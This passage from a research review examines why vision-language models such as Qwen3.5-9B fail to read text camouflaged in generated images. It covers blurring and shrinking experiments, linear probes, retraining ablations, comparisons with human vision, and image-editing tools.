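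A result from Tu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the redundancy account. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original picture plus a copy that they filtered, shrank to a tenth of its width and pasted onto a white canvas of the original size. The copy added about 960 tokens, and 99% of its area was blank. The model read fewer than 3% of the large characters from the original alone, but 76.1% when it also had the copy. If near-identical tokens made the letters hard to read, adding hundreds of identical white ones should have made them harder to read. Blank tokens may be easier for the model to ignore than tokens showing leaves, but that would mean the texture matters more than the repetition.

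### Holding the number of tokens fixed

Shrinking a picture can change its contrast as well as its texture and token count. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues tried to separate these effects, using Qwen3.5-9B and all of SquintBench. They blurred some inputs without changing the number of tokens, and cut others to 64 tokens by pooling, which merges neighbouring parts of the picture.

| Input | Visual tokens | ANLS |
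|---|---|---|
| Original picture | about 400 | 26.4 |
| Blurred picture | about 400 | 39.3 |
| Picture pooled to 64 tokens | 64 | 29.2 |
| Same token limit, stronger blur | 64 | 67.0 |

In the last two rows, the model received 64 tokens both times, and stronger blurring more than doubled its score. Cutting the tokens from about 400 to 64 without the extra blur raised the score by less than three points. This is good evidence that fine detail interferes with reading in this model.

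Contrast explains much less than fine texture does. Raising local contrast while leaving the frequencies roughly intact lowered the score by half a point. Reducing the picture to three brightness levels raised it by 10.8 points, but that also removes much of the texture. Li and colleagues had already tested five models on a picture hiding the words "New York", using four brightness, contrast and edge-enhancement settings, and only one of the 20 attempts worked.

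Peng and colleagues also removed the middle frequencies and kept the coarse and fine ones, and the score fell to 11.2. Reading the letters evidently requires some of the middle band, so blurring helps only up to a point. At the full token count, every blur strength they tried improved the score, by 5.2 to 14.4 points, but stronger blurring wasn't always better.

These results still don't rule out token count as a cause. Pooling a picture to 64 tokens also changes its frequency content, so no row in the table shows the effect of fewer tokens alone. The two factors also seem to work together, since blurring raised the score by 13 points at about 400 tokens and by 38 points at 64. If texture were the whole problem, a blurred picture should be about as readable with 400 tokens as with 64, but no blur at about 400 tokens took the score much above 40. This comparison is rough because the blur strengths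 differed between the two conditions. A cleaner test would blur every picture once and then give the model the same smooth image at several sizes.

Two more results from the same experiments support the texture account. Peng and colleagues shrank the pictures either to an eighth of their width and height or to 40 × 40 pixels, which keeps less fine detail. Qwen3.5-9B gets 64 tokens either way, but it scored 38.2 on the first set and 68.6 on the second.

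Chen and Soydaner got a compatible result with a different method. Their system learns how much weight to give each of seven versions of a picture, including the original, a high-contrast version and a blurred one. For hidden slurs it relied mostly on the blurred version, especially when the word was faint. But blurring wasn't enough by itself. Without the learned weighting, no single filter got above about 60% balanced accuracy on the full test, where guessing would get 50%. The complete system reached 93.2%.

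### Problems for the texture explanation

The attention figures of 59.6% and 73.7% come from a CLIP encoder, which is only one component of a VLM. Tu and colleagues also checked two complete models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they used the model's attention maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals are closed, so they inferred which regions mattered by hiding parts of the picture. In both models, removing fine detail moved the focus back towards the letters and improved reading. The trend therefore isn't confined to CLIP, though two models are a small sample.

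A deeper problem is that attention on a region shows that the model drew on it, but not that it extracted anything useful. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared two designs that spread their attention over images in much the same way, and one read text far better than the other. They attribute the difference to the quality of the representations. Fine detail could therefore attract attention and also make text harder to read, without the first effect causing the second.

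Altering the tokens themselves tests cause more directly. Peng and colleagues used 200 generated pictures in which they knew where the letters were. They replaced the tokens covering the letters and a margin around them with an average background token, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 26.0% to 15.0%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen background tokens lowered it only to 24.5%.

The second result is some evidence against the idea that the background distracts the model. Neutralising background tokens that made up more than a third of all tokens didn't help it read. The interference may instead happen inside the tokens that cover the letters, where one vector has to represent both the leaves and the slight darkness of a stroke. Linear probes suggest that some information about the letters' identity survives there. The experiment wasn't designed to settle where the interference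 happens, and an average background token still resembles texture.

Large letters are the hardest thing for a simple version of the texture account to explain. If texture merely covered the letters, bigger ones should be easier to find, but models read them much less often. A bias towards fine detail could explain this, because larger letters have lower frequencies. But it can't easily explain the results Tu and colleagues got when they filtered the pictures without shrinking them. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original and three filtered copies, the most heavily filtered of which kept only patterns of up to 6 cycles per image, far too coarse for any visible texture. The model read about 90% of small and medium characters but only 42.8% of large ones. When they both filtered and shrank the pictures, it read 77.2% of the large ones.

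Size therefore seems to matter separately from texture. In these pictures, a character 600 pixels tall spans about 19 of the model's tokens from top to bottom, and the model has to combine all of them into one shape. Some models read large characters less accurately than medium ones even on a plain white background. GPT-5.2 read 99.3% of medium characters and 77.2% of large ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 97.9% and 75.0%.

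Part of that drop may come from what the pictures show. There are 232 large plain pictures, which equals the total of the set's 10 digits, 52 letters and 170 Chinese characters. The group therefore appears to consist of single characters, most of them Chinese, with no neighbouring characters to help a model guess.

Models can also respond weakly to coarse patterns when nothing competes with them. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight open models noise patterns limited to one frequency band and asked whether a pattern was present. They varied the contrast to find the level at which each model answered yes half the time. The models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, which correspond to coarse patterns. This is indirect evidence about reading, because the results changed with the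 wording of the question and camouflaged letters usually have far more contrast than a barely detectable pattern.

The leading commercial models don't all behave like Qwen3.5-9B. When Peng and colleagues shrank the SquintBench pictures to 40 × 40 pixels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8.3 to 6.3. The number of replies in which GPT-6 Astra reported being unable to read or view the picture rose from 561 to 750, and for Claude Opus 5 it rose from 0 to 112. The tiny file size may itself have caused problems, so these scores don't show that texture is harmless to the two models. Other GPT and Claude models read nearly all of DecoyBench's shaded text at 64 pixels, although that text was in English and formed clean, regular letters.

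## The explanation that models register the letters but fail to identify them

A model may detect that a picture contains letter-like shapes but fail to identify the letters. On this account, a trace of the word survives in the vision encoder, but the model fails to locate it and turn it into characters. Experiments on Qwen3.5-9B partly support this. A simple classifier can tell from the encoder's internal values whether a picture hides text, but it finds only weak evidence of which letters are there. Retraining the model one part at a time suggests that most of the weakness is in the encoder, and a smaller part is in how the language model reads the encoder's output.

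### What a linear probe measures

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the encoder lost the letters or the language model ignored them. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal values with a linear probe, a method that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They freeze the model, record a vector h from inside it for each picture, and train a small classifier on those vectors:

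score = g(w · h + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and g converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because the probe can only weight and add the values in h, a high score on new pictures means the information was already in an easily usable form.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe separates pictures with hidden text from pictures without it. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with hidden text than to a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

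*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may find information that the model never uses. A low probe score may mean only that the probe is too simple. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### Detecting text and identifying letters

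Peng and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-9B's encoder at five depths, averaging all of a picture's patch vectors into one. They first used 500 pairs of generated pictures, with hidden text in only one picture of each pair. The probes detected the hidden text with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.981, depending on the depth. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.47 to 0.52, so the probes weren't finding patterns in noise.

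The two pictures in a pair must come from the same generation process, or the probe could learn to recognise the process. Peng and colleagues therefore made the text-free pictures with ControlNet too, using an all-black conditioning image. When they made these pictures without ControlNet, the AUC rose by up to 0.03.

This control doesn't establish that the encoder registers the hidden shapes as writing. An all-black conditioning image contains no shapes, so a probe could score well by detecting any coarse pattern of light and dark. Text-free pictures built around meaningless blobs would be a stricter comparison.

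Identifying the letters was much harder. For this test, Peng and colleagues hid two or three characters in each picture, drawn from either a set of ten Chinese characters or a set of ten Latin letters. The AUC, averaged over the ten characters, peaked at 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin. If one picture contains an E and another doesn't, a probe with an AUC of 0.612 gives the picture with the E a higher score about 61 times in 100.

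The method partly explains the low score. Averaging the patch vectors discards their positions, and an E differs from an F only by one extra bar in a particular place. The probe can tell them apart only if the encoder has already combined the strokes and stored the result in the vectors. After Peng and colleagues retrained the model to read camouflaged text, the probe's Latin AUC was still only 0.779, yet the model scored 94.2 out of 100 on the Latin letters in SquintBench. The two tests used different pictures, but the contrast suggests that this kind of probe can badly understate what a model can read.

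The original model also makes little use, in its answers, of the signal that text is present. In a separate check, Qwen3.5-9B reported no text in 123 of 256 pictures that contained text. A model that used the signal well could at least report that there is writing it can't read.

When the model tries to transcribe the text, its guesses follow language more than shape. Peng and colleagues examined the wrong characters that the model considered likely at 120 character positions. On average, the probabilities of these characters had a correlation of 0.555 with the probabilities the model gave them without the picture, but only 0.126 with how closely they resembled the hidden character. Retraining raised the correlation with shape to 0.286 and left the correlation with language almost unchanged. The original model therefore seems to get too little visual evidence about the character and to fill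 in the rest from language.

### Telling the probe where the letters are

If only a few patches carry the encoder's information about the letters, averaging all the patches would dilute it. Peng and colleagues tested this by averaging only the patches on the letters, and the AUC rose to 0.774.

In that test, the letter's shape determines which patches go into the average, so the selection could reveal the letter to the probe. The researchers ran two controls with the same number of patches. Shifting the letter-shaped selection to another position gave 0.649, and picking patches at random from the area around the text gave 0.684. The shape of the selection alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

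These three figures appear to be averages over the two scripts. Patches from the text area scored higher than the same number from the whole picture, so their score of 0.684 is unlikely to be for Chinese alone, where whole-picture patches already scored 0.718. The whole-picture average over both scripts is about 0.665. Knowing roughly where the text is then adds about 0.02, and knowing exactly where the strokes are adds about 0.11.

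Peng and colleagues conclude that selecting the right places is an important factor in reading the text. But the gain from the rough location is small, and a reader who knew exactly which patches the strokes covered would already know the letter. The test is good evidence that the patches on the letters contain more information than the rest of the picture, but weaker evidence that a model would read the word if it were merely directed to the right area.

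### Why a smaller copy helps without adding information

When Peng and colleagues gave the unmodified model the original picture together with a copy shrunk to an eighth of its width and height, its SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to 59.0. The copy can't contain anything about the word that the original lacks, because a fixed calculation produces it from the original. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

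I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is the picture, Y is the hidden word and t is the shrinking operation. I measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about Y.

Real readers have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes them into account. They give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the contents usable to someone who couldn't break the code. Their measure compares how well a limited reader can predict the answer with and without the input:

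usable information = H(Y without input) − H(Y with input)

Each H is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best available prediction method assigns to the correct answer.

Suppose a picture hides one of ten equally likely characters. Without the picture, a reader gives the right character a probability of 0.1, so H is 3.32 bits. If the original picture doesn't help the reader, H stays at 3.32 bits and the usable information is zero. If the reader gives the right character a probability of 0.9 after seeing the thumbnail, H falls to 0.15 bits and the usable information is 3.17 bits. The thumbnail is more useful to this reader, although the original contains at least as much information.

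Shrinking an image of camouflaged text averages away details such as leaves and keeps the broad strokes, which the model does poorly on its own. But this improvement doesn't show where the model fails on the original image. The encoder processes the smaller copy separately and produces new visual tokens, which may identify letters that the original's tokens don't. The copy would help whether the encoder had failed on the original or the language model had overlooked what the encoder supplied.

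### Retraining one part at a time

Peng and colleagues came closer to distinguishing these possibilities by retraining only some parts of Qwen3.5-9B. In their own training method, the model learns from a frozen copy of itself that also receives the shrunken picture and the correct answer. They repeated part of the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions. The table gives SquintBench scores.

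| Parts retrained | Peng and colleagues' method | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Language model only | 29.25 | 27.29 |
| Vision encoder only | 71.12 | not reported |
| Both | 88.61 | 72.47 |

Retraining the encoder alone added almost 45 points, so the original language model could read much of the text once the encoder represented it better. Retraining the language model added less than three points under either method. It should have helped much more if the encoder had already been supplying clear letters that the language model failed to read.

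The language model gained little in reading camouflaged text, even though training changed it considerably. Ordinary fine-tuning of the language model alone cut its score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 95.9 to 50.4.

The ablation therefore suggests that weak encoding is the main problem and that poor read-out, the language model's failure to use what it receives, contributes less. Retraining both parts scored 17 points higher than retraining the encoder alone, so the language model also benefits from retraining once the encoder has improved. These results come from one model and one set of training pictures, and a different training method might extract more from the original tokens.

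Locating the letters may be one of the encoder's functions, since patches first exchange information there. If the encoder doesn't join the patches of a stroke into one shape, the language model has to do it. The probe and ablation results are compatible if traces of the letters are present in the right patches but the encoder hasn't combined them into a form the language model can easily use.

Peng and colleagues repeated their token-replacement test on the retrained model. When they replaced the tokens on and around the letters with average background tokens, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of background tokens had no real effect. The retrained model clearly relies on the tokens at the letters' locations, but it is unclear how it still read most of the text without them. The encoder may have spread information about the letters to tokens further away, or the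 identical replacement tokens may have left a letter-shaped patch that the model could read.

Research on other visual tasks tends to attribute more of the failure to the language model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that VLMs did far worse than their own vision encoders at tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. In the paper's retraining experiments, updating the language model gave the largest improvement, the opposite of the result for camouflaged text.

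Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that in 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed but failed to use it. When they allow for imperfect probes, their lower bounds are 61.0% and 77.5%.

The difference probably comes from what encoders learn to represent. The colour of a car is common in photographs and captions, and a simple probe can often recover it, but a probe poorly recovers an unusual feature such as a letter made of shadows between trees. The general finding that VLMs fail to use information their encoders represent therefore doesn't directly apply to hidden words.

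### What CLIP's captions teach

Training data may explain why an encoder represents camouflaged letters so weakly, as Qu and colleagues argue for CLIP. The captions CLIP learned from usually describe the most prominent content, so training on them did little to teach it to represent a second layer of meaning. Pictures of this kind were also rare in the training data, which CLIP's developers collected before 2021.

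Qu and colleagues tested whether the scene dominates CLIP's embedding of each picture, a vector that represents the whole image. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, pictures generated from the same scene prompt grouped together whatever text they hid. The embeddings were also more similar to those of the scene prompts than to those of the hidden messages. Maps of the regions that CLIP linked to particular words marked visible things such as a truck or red bricks, but not the hidden symbol.

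A plot of this kind shows the largest differences between pictures, so a weak signal from the hidden word could be present without changing how the pictures are grouped. The similarity comparison also favours the scene, because the prompts were detailed descriptions and the messages were mostly single words or short phrases. A VLM usually receives a vector for each patch, and these vectors may retain information that the whole-image embedding loses.

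Qu and colleagues' classifiers provide some evidence that a weak signal remains. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures hiding hateful content from pictures hiding harmless content, with about half in each group. It was right 62.2% of the time on the frozen CLIP encoder and 82.3% of the time when they also retrained the encoder. This matches the pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, although the classifier only had to sort messages into two groups, not read them.

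The caption argument is too broad, because captions do teach CLIP to notice ordinary text. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined about two billion captioned pictures from the web. They detected text in 54.6% of them, and about six in ten of the pictures with text had captions that repeated at least one of the words.

Erasing the repeated words from the pictures lowered CLIP's average score for how well picture and caption matched from 0.336 to 0.299. Erasing randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.334. CLIP had helped to select this collection, so the figures don't describe its own training data exactly, but they show that CLIP responds strongly to visible words. Its training data had many captions that repeat printed words, and probably very few that repeat words formed by a scene's shadows.

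Evidence from CLIP may not apply to newer encoders. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL starts from a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and continues training it on pictures of varying resolution. It also passes features from several depths of the encoder to the language model, so information that fades in the later layers can still reach the language model. Qwen, the developer of both model families, describes Qwen3.5 as using "early fusion" training, in which a model learns from image and text tokens together. Both models still did poorly on SquintBench. The probes show that Qwen3.5-9B also represents hidden letters weakly, but they don't show whether captions are the cause. Researchers could test this directly by training the same encoder with and without captions that mention camouflaged words, then comparing how well each version identifies the letters.

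## Whether people see differently or only get to step back

People may read camouflaged text because their vision assembles scattered parts into whole shapes better than a model's, or because they can squint, move back and look again, while a model usually gets one fixed view. The evidence partly supports both explanations. People miss many hidden words at first glance, and coarser copies of a picture help models a great deal. But in a rough comparison where neither side had much chance to change its view, people still led the best model by 38 points.

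### Shape and texture

Researchers compared people and machines on shape before today's VLMs existed. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's texture, and asked people and image classifiers to name the object. Their measure, shape bias, is the share of decisions that follow the outline:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

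A reader that answers "cat" to 60 of 100 such pictures, "elephant" to 20 and something else to the rest has a shape bias of 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. People score about 0.96, while many classifiers of that period mostly followed the texture.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight: Evaluating Abstract Shape Recognition in Vision-Language Models*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested VLMs on a dataset called IllusionBench. They started with plain shapes of objects, logos and icons that the models could already recognise, then used ControlNet to arrange the elements of a scene, such as a market or an ocean, into those shapes. Most of the 14 models named the shape in only 10% to 30% of the pictures, and nearly all named the scene more often than the shape.

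The 60 people who checked samples of the pictures scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing those scores with the models' because the people had seen instructions with solved examples. When the researchers gave five models up to eight solved examples, shape recognition didn't improve consistently, so a lack of examples probably wasn't the main obstacle. CLIP did unusually well on museum scenes, where the generator sometimes drew the shape as a sculpture. In those pictures, the shape was an object with its own outline, and CLIP didn't have to piece it together from other things.

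These results from 2019 and 2024 look like evidence that models can't organise an image into shapes. A newer experiment weakens that reading. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before giving them to an open version of CLIP, without retraining it. They also measured error consistency, which shows whether two readers fail on the same pictures:

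error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement score of 1 means they agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

| Reader | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
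| Model, original pictures | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Model, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Model, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Blurring gave the model the same shape bias as people and made its mistakes more like theirs. Its preference for texture therefore depended on fine detail in its input, and without that detail it could use shape.

People in this comparison had no time to squint or step back, though, because they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because the eye and the first stages of visual processing already weaken fine detail at such short exposures, which would give people a coarser view without any effort. The blur that best matched people's errors was also close to published measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds.

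It's unclear how far this applies to hidden words. The task was to name one of 16 kinds of object, and Wolff and colleagues didn't test longer exposures. Viewers in Schyns and Oliva's 1994 experiment named the fine picture, not the coarse one, after only 150 milliseconds, so the eye's filtering doesn't guarantee that people will see the coarse layer.

### The band of frequencies people use

People may also be better at ignoring detail that doesn't belong to what they are trying to recognise. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. Fourteen people and 76 image classifiers sorted low-contrast grey photographs into 16 kinds of object, with noise added to one of seven bands of spatial frequencies. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the person or classifier depends on that band.

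People depended on a band about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was about twice its lowest. Solomon and Pelli had found the same width for letters in 1994, and later work extended the result to different alphabets, fonts and sizes. The classifiers depended on bands two to four times as wide, so noise that people could ignore still disrupted them.

The wall of leaves from the worked example shows how much this could matter. Its letters sit at 16 cycles per image and its leaves at 100, which is log₂(100 ÷ 16), or about 2.6 octaves higher. Subramanian and colleagues describe each reader's sensitivity with a bell-shaped curve. At a distance of d octaves from the centre of a band w octaves wide, sensitivity as a fraction of its peak is

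relative sensitivity = 2^(−(2d/w)²)

If the band is centred on the letters, a reader with a one-octave band has practically no sensitivity to the leaves. Sensitivity to the leaves is under 1% for a two-octave band and about 30% for a four-octave band, so a reader with a four-octave band would have to separate the letters from a good deal of leaf texture.

The calculation assumes that the reader has already settled on the letters' spatial frequency, but someone who sees a wall of leaves has no reason to start at that frequency. A narrow band could therefore explain why people overlook a word at first and then read it easily. This is a conjecture, because neither study used camouflaged text. The 76 networks were object classifiers, and VLMs may behave differently.

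### Characters that squinting doesn't help with

Some damaged writing is easy for people to read even though blurring it would only make it harder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and laid the first half, in red, over the second, in green, so HARDWARE becomes a red HARD on top of a green WARE.

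The ten participants read everything correctly. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, at 20%. The models' success varied from 0% on "hardware" to 56% on "keyboard", while people reported no real difference in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to people's knowledge of how writing is put together, which lets them decide which strokes belong to which character.

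This is the best evidence that people do more than look at a coarser picture, since both halves of each word have equally sharp edges. But the comparison was uneven. Every English prompt told the model to answer without explanation or thinking. The more detailed English prompt also described the two halves as diagonally fused, although the researchers had overlaid them. The models also had no image tools, and a program that separated the red letters from the green ones might have made the task much easier. The experiment shows that people can sort overlapping strokes without changing how they view the image, but it is weaker evidence that models can't.

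### What people miss at first glance

People lose much of their advantage when they see only the original picture, and see it briefly or without looking for a large-scale pattern. Qu and colleagues successfully hid a slur or a hate symbol in 1,571 pictures. Their annotators noticed the hidden content in 1,031 of them in the first round, when they saw the original at a fixed size, and in the other 540 only in a second round, with blurred and zoomed-out versions.

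Even though the annotators knew which messages to look for, they at first overlooked 59% of the hidden words and phrases, compared with 19% of the symbols. Part of that difference may come from the generator, because the researchers used a higher conditioning strength for symbols.

IlluChar's participants had similar trouble. Tu and colleagues report that the detailed backgrounds drew participants' attention first, which fits the drop in accuracy to 60.0% when participants had only one second per picture.

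But stepping back can't be the whole explanation. Qu and colleagues' annotators saw the message in 248 of the 604 pictures that hid words without any blurring. The best of nine VLMs correctly flagged only about one in ten of the 604 as hateful, so even if all its successes were among those 248, it caught no more than a quarter of them. The comparison is indirect, because the models had to judge whether a picture was hateful, not read out the hidden words.

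### Telling a model to look coarsely

Telling a model to look coarsely has almost no effect unless the picture itself changes. Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to imagine squinting raised its score on IlluChar's realistic scenes only from 3.8% to 3.9%, and DecoyBench's guided prompt was about as ineffective. When Tu and colleagues instead gave the model the original image and three filtered and shrunken copies, it scored 77.2%.

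Longer reasoning doesn't substitute for a new view either, because the model is still working from the same visual tokens. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for a detailed step-by-step prompting method on SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images with text that models find hard to read. The method beat every general-purpose model in the comparison on tiny and artistic text but scored 0.0% on text hidden in AI-generated illusions.

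### Models that change the picture themselves

A model can get a new view if it has a tool for editing the image. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, to use such a tool. While answering, the model can call one of six operations: crop, resize, rotate, flip, remove noise or detect edges. A program edits the image, the vision encoder processes the result, and the model continues with both versions available. Training rewarded correct answers and reduced part of the reward when the model used more than two operations.

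VACoT scored 74.1% on HC-Bench's hidden text, while its starting model scored 4.5%. Across the whole benchmark, VACoT resized pictures in 67.8% of its answers and used no operations in 13.8%. This is strong evidence that being able to change the view helps models as well as people.

The 74.1% isn't directly comparable with the two human readers' 35.7%. It works out to about 41.5 of the 56 text pictures, so Xu and colleagues seem to have asked two questions per picture or given half marks. If they asked two, one could be the easier question that names the hidden text. VACoT had also been trained on synthetic hidden-text pictures made with QR Code Monster.

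A second benchmark, AdvOCR, separates the effect of the tools from that of training. It has 100 questions about text that is hard for models to read, including hidden, tiny and deliberately distorted text. VACoT answered 55% correctly with its tools and 22% when the researchers forbade it to use them, while the model it was trained from answered 13%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on getting an altered image, though forbidding tools that the model had been trained to use may also have hurt it in other ways.

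Having tools isn't enough. Xu and colleagues forced two models without this training to choose an operation before answering. GPT-5-mini improved from 13% to 23% on AdvOCR, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 15% to 25%. These gains are far smaller than VACoT's, which the researchers attribute to poor choices of operation. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers wrote the benchmark's questions to make GPT-5 fail.

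The same paper includes a test of Thyme, a model that can write code to edit images. Its versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 1.8% and 0.9% on HC-Bench's hidden text, no better than ordinary models of similar size. Thyme could have shrunk the pictures, but it either didn't or chose the wrong settings. A person who senses that a scene looks odd knows to step back, but a model that detects only an ordinary street has nothing to prompt it to edit the image. Both versions are small, so their failure is weak evidence about how a leading model with a code environment would perform.

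A model can evidently learn to read at least some camouflaged text from one fixed view, so the lack of a second look doesn't make the task impossible. Cao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with guidance from a copy of itself that saw transformed pictures. After training, the model received only the originals. It correctly answered 82.9% of questions about text blended into AI-generated pictures, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi-K3 scored between 5.7% and 17.1%. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 35 questions, and the trained model scored just 8.2% on SmuggleBench's illusions.

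### An experiment that would separate the explanations

IlluChar comes closest to testing both people and models under both conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across IlluChar's scenes and noise textures, weighted by the number of pictures of each kind.

| Reader | Little chance to change the view | Several views |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.0 (one second per picture) | 99.4 (no time limit, free to move) |
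| Six models | 1.9–21.6 (original only) | 53.7–86.8 (original and three filtered, shrunk copies) |

Extra views added 39 points for people and 49 to 71 points for each model. The gap between people and the best model shrank from 38 points to 13. Having several views therefore explains much of people's advantage in the usual tests, but people seem to get more than models from a single look.

That conclusion is tentative. One second is long enough for several eye movements and perhaps a quick squint, and the participants had already taken the untimed test. Tu and colleagues also chose the models' extra views for them, making the copies with settings they had tuned on small samples of pictures with hidden characters.

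A better experiment would use new pictures and four conditions. One group of people would rest their chins on a support at a fixed distance and see each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. A second group would have unlimited time and could move freely. Each model would answer once from the original file alone and once, in a separate session, with a tool for shrinking, blurring and cropping the picture any number of times. People and models would get the same instructions and solved examples, and only exact matches would count as correct.

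If people read the hidden words better than models only because they can step back, people who can't step back should do about as badly as models without tools, and models with tools should come close to people who can. If people organise images differently, they should stay well ahead of models without tools even when they can't step back, and people who can step back should stay ahead of models with tools. Overlaid words like those of Zhang and colleagues would make a useful control, because shrinking the image doesn't separate their strokes.

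About a third of the pictures should contain no text, so that a reader can't gain by reporting words in every picture. Showing the pictures briefly at two distances would separate the optical effect of distance from the benefit of a second look. The hidden text should be a single character or a short word, because a person may need more than 200 milliseconds to read a long string even in plain black on white.

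## Whether blurring, shrinking or training closes the gap

Blurring, shrinking and training all help models read camouflaged text, but no method has closed the gap on every set of pictures. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that shrinking almost solved the problem, but models scored much lower in later tests on the same pictures. Giving a model several filtered copies of a picture works better than giving it one. The largest gain on pictures from real use came from training, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SquintBench from 26.5 to 88.6 but made the model slightly worse at reading ordinary documents.

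### Why the results for shrinking conflict

Li and colleagues shrank the HC-Bench pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, keeping their proportions, and tested eleven models on them. The table compares the models' scores on the 56 hidden texts with those from two later attempts.

| Test | Models | Size after shrinking | Hidden text read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 11, including o4-mini and LLaVA-1.5 | 32 to 128 pixels | 91.1–100 |
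| Peng and colleagues | 5, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | an eighth of the width and height | 12.5–33.9 |
| Peng and colleagues | the same 5 | 40 × 40 pixels | 8.9–25.0 |
| Chen and Soydaner | Qwen2-VL-2B | 64 pixels on the longer side | 5.4 |

The last test is better known for its 2.7% figure, which also covers the 56 pictures with hidden objects. Qwen2-VL-2B recognised 16 of those objects in the original pictures and none in the thumbnails, and it read three hidden texts in both versions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also re-ran the method in *ControlTrace*. Shrinking the pictures gave better scores than direct reading on HC-Bench, but the scores were again lower than the published ones.

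The most likely cause is the follow-up question, which named the hidden text, for example by asking whether "POLO" was in the image. Li and colleagues give a single score for the thumbnails and describe the test ambiguously. They write in one place that the model gets the thumbnail with the original question, and in another that a follow-up comes after any failed direct question. The scores of 91% to 100% could therefore include pictures in which a model only agreed that a named word was present.

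Every HC-Bench picture hides something, so a model that agreed to every follow-up would score 100%. Exact-match scoring wouldn't catch this, because the question already supplies the word. The models almost never agreed when they had the original pictures, so they weren't agreeing automatically. But when a thumbnail shows vague letter shapes, it is much easier to agree that the word is "POLO" than to spell it without being told.

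This explanation is an inference that no published test confirms. Liu and colleagues found that changing the question changed the scores for shrinking by at most 7.2 points, while Li and colleagues' scores differ from Peng and colleagues' by at least 57 points. Liu and colleagues' result counts against the explanation only if one of their alternative questions named the hidden text.

Thumbnail size explains less. Li and colleagues chose their range by testing five models on a single picture, which hid "New York". They don't give the size they used for each picture. Trying several sizes and keeping the best answer would have raised the scores, though they don't report doing so. Peng and colleagues shrank their pictures to an eighth of the original size, about 64 to 180 pixels, so some of their thumbnails were larger than the recommended range. The 64-pixel thumbnails were well inside it and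 still failed.

Automatic resizing complicates comparisons of results by thumbnail size. Qwen3.5-9B enlarges small files to about 256 × 256 pixels, but another model might keep the same file at its original size or enlarge it further. Two groups that report the same thumbnail size may therefore have given their models quite different inputs.

Chen and Soydaner argue that their thumbnails failed because extreme shrinking leaves too little signal for a small model's encoder. That may be true of Qwen2-VL-2B, but Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model of similar size, read about 70% of IlluChar's realistic scenes when given filtered and shrunken copies along with the original. Model size also can't explain the low scores of Claude Opus 5 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, since LLaVA-1.5, with only 7 billion parameters, reportedly read 91% of the texts.

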